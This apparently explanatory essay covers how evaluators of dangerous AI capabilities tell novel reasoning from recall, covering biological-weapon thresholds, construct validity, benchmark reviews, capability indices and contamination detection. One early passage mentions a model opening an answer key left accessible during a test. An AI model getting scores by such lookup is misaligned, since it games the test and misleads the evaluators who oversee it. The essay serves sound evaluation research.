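# Telling novel reasoning apart from recall when assessing dangerous AI capabilities

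## What the question is and why the answer changes the risk

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do something that could cause severe harm. Testers worry most about models helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research. The companies that build the models run most of these tests themselves, usually before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, developed some of the biology tests with outside groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and had METR, an independent evaluator, test the model's capacity for AI research. Governments test models too. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 for this purpose.

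Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Testers use the scores to compare models with each other or with people. For instance, the Virology Capabilities Test is a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images. Human experts averaged 22% on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Anthropic treats any model that matches the experts as notable. Other evaluations have no answer key. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they got. An uplift trial compares how well people do at a task with and without the model.

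Someone has to judge whether a model's score means it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer has publicly said it will add safeguards or change its plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists such thresholds with the protections planned for each. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly, writing "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the company's November models.

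A model can reach a correct answer by recalling it or by reasoning it out, so a risk assessment depends a good deal on what the assessors think a high score means.

### Four routes to a correct answer

Here is an example of a harmless question. A recipe makes enough batter for a round cake tin 20 cm across. How much batter does a 30 cm tin of the same depth need? The options are 1.5, 2, 2.25 and 3 times as much, and the right answer is 2.25.

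One route is recall, which means producing all or most of an answer from material seen in training. Cookery sites are full of tin conversions, and a model trained on web text may have stored this one, or even this exact question with its answer. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in the training data.

A shortcut is a feature of the question that gives away the answer. Here, 2.25 is the only option with two decimal places, so it looks like the only one somebody calculated rather than made up. A model can pick it without using any of the information about cake.

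Solution lookup means finding an existing answer during the test. A model with web access might search for a conversion chart, or the testers might have left the answer key in a folder the model can open, which happens more often than it should.

Another way to get the answer is to reason it out. The depth is the same, so the batter needed is proportional to the area of the tin's base, and that area is proportional to the square of the width. The larger tin is 30/20 = 1.5 times as wide, so it needs 1.5² = 2.25 times as much batter.

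Every one of these routes earns full marks, and a benchmark that records only the chosen option cannot separate them. But they lead to very different results on the next question. If the tins are changed to 23 cm and 31 cm, and the options and web access are removed, a model that worked the problem out will still find the right answer (about 1.82 times as much). A model that relied on the chart, the decimals or the answer key probably won't. Many published methods for telling the routes apart are more careful versions of this change.

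Lookup is harder to judge because it isn't always a flaw in the test. A real attacker would also have the web, which is partly why Anthropic gave its red teamers a model with web search and research tools. Finding a good source and using it properly is part of the ability being tested, but opening the answer key is not, since no answer key exists outside the test.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

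Debates about language models often come down to whether the model is reasoning or reciting. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms instead of two, and defines them by how a model gets from question to answer.

They define memorization as reproducing "a previously observed token sequence with near token-exact fidelity", where a token is one of the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Memorization tends to fail when the wording changes more than slightly. In their sample question, the task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Even a clever person who had never met the term could not derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from the question.

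Comprehension is a looser kind of association that holds when the wording changes. In the example given, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can choose "populated areas" from the options in one step because it is so close in meaning to "people". Comprehension in this sense is weaker than in the everyday sense, because the model need not grasp why the answer is right.

Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect those in the question to those in the answer. Nwadike and colleagues write it as a chain of states in which the system computes $s_1 = f_1(x)$ from the input $x$, then $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$, and so on, until a stopping condition $H(x, s_k) = 1$ shows that it has reached the goal. A series of steps counts as reasoning only if the choice of each next step, and the number of steps $k$, depend on what the system has found so far. Their example is a logic question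 about a study in which a special education programme for children aged three to five appeared to help them later at school. Somebody concludes that every child should have a similar programme. To find the flaw, a solver has to test each option against the argument until one undermines it. The correct option is that many of the children in the study had already received some other education without the investigators knowing.

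This is a strict standard. A model that has learnt to divide the widths and then square the result will get every cake tin right, including sizes that no website lists, but it is running a fixed two-step procedure and by this definition might not be reasoning at all. An answer can therefore be new even when the method is routine. A model can also search step by step and arrive at something that has been in textbooks for a century.

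Contamination makes the categories hard to separate. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems of a certain style with a model that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real search to solve the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern, something like muscle memory. If the test questions themselves, or near copies, were in the training data, the test measures memorization. The problem can be the same in all these cases because the difference lies in the model's training history, which outsiders seldom know in any detail.

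Recombination falls between repeating and inventing. It means joining known facts or methods into an answer that was not itself in the training data. For example, a model that knows the formula for the area of a circle, and knows that batter has to fill a tin, can work out how much batter to use in a tin that nobody has written about. The model recalls both facts, but its answer only just meets the definition of novel reasoning, which is reaching a solution that neither the training data nor the test materials contain. Other answers go further by joining methods from distant fields or by adding a step that no source supplies, and there is no obvious point at which recombination becomes invention. Much good human science is also recombination. When interpreting a score, it is therefore more useful to ask how far beyond its sources the model had to go than to ask whether it reasoned or remembered.

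Anthropic's red teamers rate the help a model gives from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 1 means it gave a rudimentary synthesis of the published record, such as a junior specialist might manage. A 2 saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is for rare insights that few experts in the world could offer. The scale measures how useful the answer was, which is only loosely related to whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. A model with very broad knowledge of the literature might reach 3 on recall alone, and even a 4 could in principle come from an obscure paper that the raters had never read.

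### Why recall is not the same as safety

It is tempting to treat "the model only repeats what is published" as good news. Whether it is depends on the threat.

Someone who wanted to make a weapon that already exists and has been written about would not need a new idea. They would need to find the relevant material, tell which parts are reliable, and fit it all together, which is hard without training. A model that has learned the literature and can explain it as often as needed may remove much of that difficulty without any original reasoning. For a weapon that nobody has made before, the literature covers only part of the work, and the model or its users must supply the rest.

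Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons follow this distinction. CB-1 covers known weapons, and a model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Both the July 2026 policy and the September card for Mythos 5.1 say a model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-resourced team could use such a model for the whole job, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

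The policy's footnotes make the CB-2 definition much more concrete. The weapons are those that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. "A small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world where the best AI models are those from 2023, so that a new model doesn't look harmless just because last year's model could do the same.

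Anthropic explained why it keeps two thresholds in its April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. To meet CB-1, a model must be able to pull together the published record and give the guidance that a typical expert could give. Anthropic accepted that such a model might also speed up a capable team pursuing something new. But it reasoned that if this were enough for CB-2, the higher threshold would be "meaningless", because it would be the same as the lower one.

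The definition of CB-2 at the time covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to get weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, since they made such people generally more productive. It said that it meant something larger, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. On May 26, 2026, it revised the definition "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision raised the amount of help required from assisting experts to replacing them, and lowered the scale of harm required from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it.

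The new wording mattered by June, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Someone who had read only the April definition might have expected the opposite verdict, although that definition required a worse weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about "looking only at that path". That worry seems right, because a model could make a new weapon more likely by speeding up ten ordinary experts without ever replacing a rare one. Mowshowitz also expects developers to change a threshold if their models technically cross it in a way that seems harmless.

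Anthropic has since treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but placed it below CB-2, citing weak novel ideation and mistakes that only an expert would catch, among other reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, reached the same conclusion, as did the company's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and its successors wider biology restrictions even though it held that none of them had reached CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 essay, takes this as a sign that many real decisions fall between the two thresholds, and proposes warning levels there.

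Neither threshold mentions reasoning. CB-1 is about helping people and CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists. A model might conceivably replace them by only recombining what is already known, if they are rare because they have read so widely. How a model reaches its answers is still useful evidence, because a model that can only retrieve is unlikely to replace someone valued for knowing what to do when the literature has no answer.

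### Two opposite errors

Suppose a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and the model beats experts by a wide margin because it has memorised the answers. The score then lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is named for. A developer who takes the score at face value may hold back a harmless model, or add filters that block biologists who would have used it well.

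The risk depends on what the model has memorised. A model that has memorised only the answers to 300 test questions can't help with a new one. If it has memorised the literature the examiners drew those questions from, it can help with most other questions on the subject, including the ones an attacker would ask. People say "it's just memory" in both cases, but it is a reason to worry less only when the model has memorised just the test answers.

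Dismissing a model's real ability as memory makes the model seem safer than it is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn of a related mistake. Safety assessments often assume that tacit knowledge is indispensable, meaning hands-on skill that people supposedly learn only by practice and that no document contains. If so, a model that has learned only from documents can do limited harm. Brent and McKelvey doubt this assumption and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case about explosives cannot settle the matter for biology, where the work is different, but it puts some of the burden of proof on anyone who says that written knowledge is not enough.

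In August 2024, Luca Righetti explained why the results of such tests are so open to dispute, using the example of an imagined head of an AI company who works through harder and harder tests. The model does well on biology questions that are difficult to answer with a search engine, but this shows only that it has knowledge. The British institute had found that models did about as well on such questions as PhD students who had an hour per question and full use of the web. The company then tests whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Models at the time did far worse than PhD researchers on this test, which is reassuring. Had the model passed, a sceptic could still have said that a layperson wouldn't know what to ask it or couldn't carry out its advice. Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing is that it's dangerous, because a model that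 can't do the easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one.

Righetti feared that models would pass every existing test before any of them was convincing enough to justify costly action. The suggested remedy was to work backwards from a trial that would convince people, in which novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet.

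Recall, shortcuts and lookup make the imbalance worse because all three raise scores. A pass therefore means much less, while a failure is just as reassuring as before. Failures can also mislead, because the model may not have had a fair chance. In the troubleshooting test, the human experts could use tools and the models could not. Models also refuse some dangerous questions that they could answer, which is why Anthropic runs several of its biology tests on a version without the usual safety training.

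In 2024, models still failed enough evaluations to be reassuring. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning that it scored too high for those evaluations to rule out dangerous capabilities. The company also said it had to rely more on trends and on the impressions of people who used the model. In November, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but still wanted to know what kind of higher score would have changed it.

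## What makes a test measure the ability it names

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. By the 1950s they were testing people for anxiety, intelligence and other traits they couldn't observe directly, so they had no simple way to check the scores. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a general answer in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". A construct is the trait or ability a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is how well the scores support claims about it. No single experiment can establish construct validity. Researchers start from a theory of how the construct should relate to things they can observe, then check whether the scores fit.

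The ability to help someone make a weapon is a construct in this sense. Testers can count a model's right answers about viruses, but they need an argument to conclude from that count that the model is dangerous, and several steps in that argument can be wrong.

### Kinds of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides construct validity into several kinds, most of which psychologists have used for decades. These kinds apply just as well to tests for hazardous skills.

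A test has content validity when its questions sample every important part of the ability it names. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. It is fairly safe to read the score as skill at troubleshooting, but not as the ability to run a weapons project from start to finish, because the questions leave out planning, getting materials and much else.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with a separate measure that people already trust. Anthropic's internal test CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood at a past moment and has it diagnose real problems that engineers solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, but staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic thought the test might be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1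 ran shorter investigations on the same budget. But staff impressions are an unreliable criterion too. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff had earlier overestimated how much Mythos Preview sped them up.

Predictive validity is the same idea, except that the outside measure is taken later. A biology benchmark has predictive validity if the models that score highest on it later help novices most in a laboratory. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, but nobody can check this until such a model exists.

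Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the real setting. Anthropic tests whether models can run influence campaigns on their own, and a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range the company associates with a harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the model's targets were simulated people.

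Convergent and discriminant validity come from a 1959 article by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant). Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a laboratory tests many models on virology and hacking, using both multiple-choice questions and practical tasks for each subject. The two virology scores should correlate more strongly than the two multiple-choice scores. If the multiple-choice scores correlate more strongly instead, the tests may mostly be measuring skill at multiple choice.

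Comparing scores from two tests of the same skill can reveal that one has leaked, because a leaked test's scores will agree poorly with those from an unleaked test. If both have leaked, their scores may agree very well, and the comparison would then miss the leak.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers consider any of this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. To be included, an article had to present a new or substantially changed benchmark and give results for language models.

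One expert per article answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second expert answered the same questions for 46 randomly chosen articles. Their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate at best, so the percentages are less exact than they look when reported to decimal places.

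Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The experts judged that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the field has several rival definitions or no clear one. Reasoning was among the most common things measured (18.5%). Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program only checks whether the model's answer is the same as a stored one.

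The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many dangerous-capability evaluations. Its figures therefore describe the research field that those evaluations draw on, not the evaluations themselves. Private tests could be better or worse, and outsiders have less information to judge them by.

### Advice that bears on recall

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, most of which touch on recall. They advise test designers to define precisely what they are measuring and, where the field has no agreed definition, to say at least what does not count. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

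Designers should also make sure that a test measures only the construct. Tests of commonsense reasoning, for instance, have difficulty separating a model's reasoning from what it already knows. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the necessary knowledge separately and adjusting the scores, so that missing knowledge isn't counted as poor reasoning. The separate test can show whether the model knew the facts it needed, but not whether it already knew the answer.

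The choice of questions also affects what a test measures. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it calculates with awkward numbers. Reusing questions from old exams and benchmarks adds another risk, because the model is more likely to have seen them in training.

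Bean and colleagues advise checking for contamination, keeping some questions unpublished, and finding out whether models have probably seen the benchmark's source materials. They count partial answers and closely related information as threats, along with the questions themselves. They also describe a slower kind of leak, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and, over the years, the whole field comes to fit that benchmark, even if nobody ever trains on the questions.

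When a test covers known weapons, testers are partly worried that the model has learned what the sources say. Finding those sources in the training data can therefore invalidate a claim about the model's reasoning but support a claim about its risk.

Bean and colleagues also ask test designers to study the models' errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as a strict answer format, the test needs revising. They cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which models attempted tasks repeatedly and some of their rarer answers scored highly. The models were therefore capable of the tasks, but a single attempt would probably not have shown this.

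As a worked example, Bean and colleagues appraise GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. It does well in that its creators defined both the task and the construct, wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them, and reported results over several runs. They also noticed that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, and gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built this help into the benchmark, for example by accepting an expression such as 3 × 14 and letting a program work it out, so that all models face the same conditions.

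Other parts of the appraisal are less favourable. The creators attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning but didn't measure the two separately or publish an analysis of errors. Bean and colleagues would also add a set of unpublished problems and a canary string, which is a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar problems, probably because contamination had raised their scores on the original.

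The verdict is that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that readers should be more careful when they take it as a test of logical reasoning. That seems fair. The same caution applies to tests in biology and hacking, where nearly everyone is more interested in the wider conclusion than in the score itself.

### Estimating an ability from many tests

Many benchmarks together might still give a decent estimate of an ability, even if each one is this unreliable. Ryan Kearns, one of the reviewers, pursues this idea in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Kearns writes that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on one mathematics benchmark.

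The simplest formal tool is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden traits from test scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of scores that one AI model gets on $p$ tests. The list $f$ gives the model's levels on $k$ hidden abilities, called factors, with $k$ smaller than $p$. $L$ is a $p$-by-$k$ table whose entry $L_{i,j}$, called a loading, is how strongly ability $j$ affects the score on test $i$. The list $e$ contains one error per test, which covers anything peculiar to that test, such as confusing wording.

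With two factors, biology and programming, a model's virology score might be 0.8 times its biology level plus 0.1 times its programming level, plus an error. Researchers see only the scores, so they collect them for many models and use a program to estimate the loadings (here, 0.8 and 0.1) that best explain which scores rise and fall together.

The loadings express convergent and discriminant validity numerically. If tests $a$ and $b$ are both meant to measure ability $c$, then $L_{a,c}$ and $L_{b,c}$ should both be above zero. If test $d$ is meant to measure something else, $L_{d,c}$ should be smaller than either.

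Item response theory works at the level of single questions. Its three-parameter curve gives the probability that test-taker $j$ answers question $i$ correctly:

$$P_{ij} = c_i + (1 - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-z)}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the test-taker's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how steeply the curve rises, and so how sharply the question separates people just below its difficulty from people just above. The guessing rate $c_i$ is the chance that someone with no ability answers correctly, which is 1/5 for a question with five options. The function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and exp raises a fixed number, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

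On a five-option question with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, a test-taker with ability 0 answers correctly 60% of the time, and one with ability 1 about 78% of the time. The curve flattens at higher abilities. Test-takers with abilities 5 and 6 answer correctly 99.5% and 99.8% of the time, so the same gap in ability barely changes the score. This flattening is how a test saturates, and only harder questions can separate such test-takers.

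### Separating size from ability

Factor analysis has a problem with language models that it doesn't have with people. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so a factor that looks like an ability may be little more than the model's size, which researchers usually measure by its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors. The factor that explained the most variation, which they called comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. They compared it with general intelligence in humans. Kearns thinks this factor largely reflects size, although size accounted for only about 25% of its variation in Ilić and Gignac's analysis.

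Kearns puts size into the equation explicitly. In what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model, AI model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters has abilities

$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j$$

where $w$ lists how quickly each ability grows with size, and $\varepsilon_j$ is how far the model is above or below what its size predicts. These abilities then produce the scores through $L$ and $e$ as before. Because scores flatten out near chance and near 100%, Kearns first straightens them with the inverse of the item response curve.

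Kearns used data from a public leaderboard of open models. Dropping 181 models with missing results left 4,395, each with scores on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The puzzles include spotting sarcasm, following objects as people swap them, and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces.

One experiment compared versions with and without size, and with and without straightened scores. Adding size improved two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise complexity, but made the fit itself slightly worse. Kearns also reports that the structured model removed a suspicious dominant factor. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, while in the structured model the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But this improvement seems to come from straightening the scores rather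 than from including size, because the version with straightened scores and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

In the other experiment, Kearns hid one set of puzzles at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the hidden set. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the main rival method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. It beat the rival on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set. Kearns claims "higher predictive accuracy" in the abstract, which is true of the averages but not yet established beyond them.

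Kearns interprets the three main factors as something like simple counting and parsing, an intuition for meaning, and reasoning over many steps, which appears mostly in the largest models. The last factor may not measure reasoning, because the program finds only groups of scores that move together, and a person names them afterwards. Burnell and colleagues also had a factor called reasoning, and GSM8K was one of the tests that contributed to it.

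None of these statistical models can separate recall from reasoning, because they use only scores, and an AI model that memorised an answer gets the same score as one that worked it out. Kearns hopes that the flaws of individual benchmarks, including contamination, will average out over many benchmarks, which works if the flaws are independent. If one test has leaked, the extra marks go into $e$ and do little harm. But if many have leaked, and the models trained on one were probably trained on the others, the scores rise together and the rise goes into the ability estimate. If larger models memorise more, part of $w \log n_j$ is memory too, though Kearns reports no test of this.

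The thesis acknowledges other limits. Its analysis is observational, so it can't establish that the abilities cause the scores. The puzzles are contrived and all multiple-choice, and none concerns safety. The sample may also contain many redundant models. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard to 591, partly because so many were redundant, whereas Kearns kept nearly all of the models from the later version. If many of Kearns's 4,395 models are closely related, they provide less information than the same number of independent models would.

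### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic began using item response theory in April 2026 to track how fast its models improve. It adapted an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. The method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. Anthropic's version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. A model doesn't have to take every test, but its score has wider error bars if it has taken fewer.

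Anthropic wanted the index mainly to watch for a sudden acceleration, which might mean that AI was speeding up its own development. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. Depending on where Anthropic split the timeline, recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, based largely on interviews with the people involved.

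Anthropic also admitted how much the result depended on the choice of benchmarks, writing that "The IRT is only as good as the underlying dataset". A different but equally reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most benchmarks in the collection were too easy for the model, so few could help estimate its ability precisely.

By September, Anthropic had come to see the jump as a one-time upward shift in the trend line, after which progress continued at its earlier pace. It estimated Mythos 5.1's score at 161.98, on a scale that sets an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 130. The 95% interval ran from 158.20 to 169.00, extending nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it. One would expect this asymmetry when hard tests are scarce, because easy tests can establish a minimum but not a maximum. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had overlapping intervals, so the order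 of the three models is uncertain.

Epoch AI described a case in June 2026 where a shortage of hard tests misled people. Many of the hacking benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so the scores didn't show a large difference in the models' ability to exploit software flaws. The difference became clear only with newer and harder tests.

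An index like this is useful for noticing that something has changed but much less useful for identifying what changed, since better memory and better reasoning could move it by the same amount.

### What developers disclose

People outside a company can judge whether its tests are valid only if the company describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these descriptions, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but not red teaming or uplift trials. Under this standard, developers should report, among other things, what threat a test is relevant to, how they scored it, which version of the model they tested and with what safeguards, how experts did on the same questions, and what result would have changed their conclusion. If a detail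 is too sensitive to publish, they can give it to an independent body that vouches for it in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard is for the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. The summary checklist has no item on whether the model might have seen the questions in training, so a developer could satisfy every item for a test that the model had memorised.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse. All three had helped write the standard, which gives them an interest in its usefulness, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment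 before finishing.

The standard lists 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives (such as marking by people or by a model) counts as one. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion at least partly on some test, and for eight, at least one report met it in full. Individual tests met far fewer. In the Gemini report, no test met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and in the Opus 4 report, no test met more than 11 of 23.

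Leaving comparisons out of a report can change how readers understand a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, and it scored somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of them on three of the six tests and roughly level on the others. The virology comparison was a little unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test.

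That virology test also misled readers of the o3 report. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been saturated at 59%, although most people wouldn't suspect saturation until scores reached 100%.

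Every report missed the same seven criteria. None described in full how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, which matters because a low score can reflect a poor attempt by the testers. None set out concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions, although Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test. None gave an example question, so readers of the Opus 4 report, for instance, cannot tell whether its private set of 33 questions on biological weapons requires fact retrieval or reasoning and planning.

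## Detecting answers the model saw in training

The direct way to check whether a model saw a test's questions in training is to search its training data, which usually only the developer can do. Everyone else has to infer it from how the model answers questions. Developers use both methods because neither is reliable alone.

### Searching the training data

The basic method is a text search that requires the benchmark's questions and answers and the full training data. A program splits each benchmark item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and looks for the same runs in every training document. It then lists the matching documents for the developer to delete or count.

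*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open-source language models, describes a typical search. The developers indexed the items of 208 benchmarks, looked for any run of 8 tokens that also occurred in a training document, and extended each match token by token. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of worked reasoning examples. Because this is a share of training documents rather than benchmark questions, a low rate can still mean many matches. At that rate, ten million documents would include 2,600 matching documents, more than the number of questions in most benchmarks.

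Anthropic explained how it filtered evaluation material out of its training data in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs, and documents that shared over 40% of their 20-token runs with an evaluation. Some reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by models still got through. One problem from AIME, a mathematics contest, required the model to find a probability as a fraction and add the numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 mistakenly subtracted 1 for a case it had already excluded, and got 27903/32768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model gave the answer as 237, which is correct. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorised the answer.

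Text searches tend to miss test questions that appear in the training data in a different form. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search misses any paraphrased or translated question. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which presents a more flexible search tool, adds the case where only the numbers differ, such as a problem in which Alice has 5 pens in the training data and 8 in the test.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how many test questions have "semantic duplicates" in a model's training data. These are training examples so close in substance to a test question that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The team searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering a 1% sample from the first stage of training and all of the data from the later stages. A program picked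 out the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which of them were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming-contest site CodeForces.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. Their reproduction of Anthropic's procedure removed 0.78% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP ones. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

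To test whether reworded copies of benchmark questions raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on such copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half that the model had not trained on. They also tried a more realistic mix, in which each question had four reworded copies among 10,000 training examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the copies. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles mostly stayed flat, which suggests that the models had improved at MuSR and not at reasoning in general. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the puzzles and might have done so whatever it learned.

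This result is a problem for test designers who publish some questions and keep the rest private. If the published questions end up in a model's training data, its scores on the private ones may rise too, even though those were not in the data.

Sometimes a developer finds that a test's questions were in the training data and has to drop the test. Anthropic found that a large fraction of the images in MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, were in Claude Mythos Preview's training data, mostly because textbooks and homework-help sites reproduce them. CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, had the same problem, but Anthropic could rewrite some of its questions and compare the scores. Few MMMU-Pro questions could be rewritten at the same difficulty, and those were all charts and figures, so testing on them would have given a biased result. Anthropic therefore left MMMU-Pro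 out of the April 2026 card. That seems right, but dropping a dangerous-capability evaluation would be harder to justify, because the developer would still have to decide whether the model is safe to release.

### Canary strings

A canary string, like the one that Bean and colleagues would have added to GSM8K, is a random-looking sequence of characters that nobody could guess. Developers can use it to find and delete copies of a benchmark. Outsiders can ask a model to produce it, and a model that gets it right must have trained on some document that included it.

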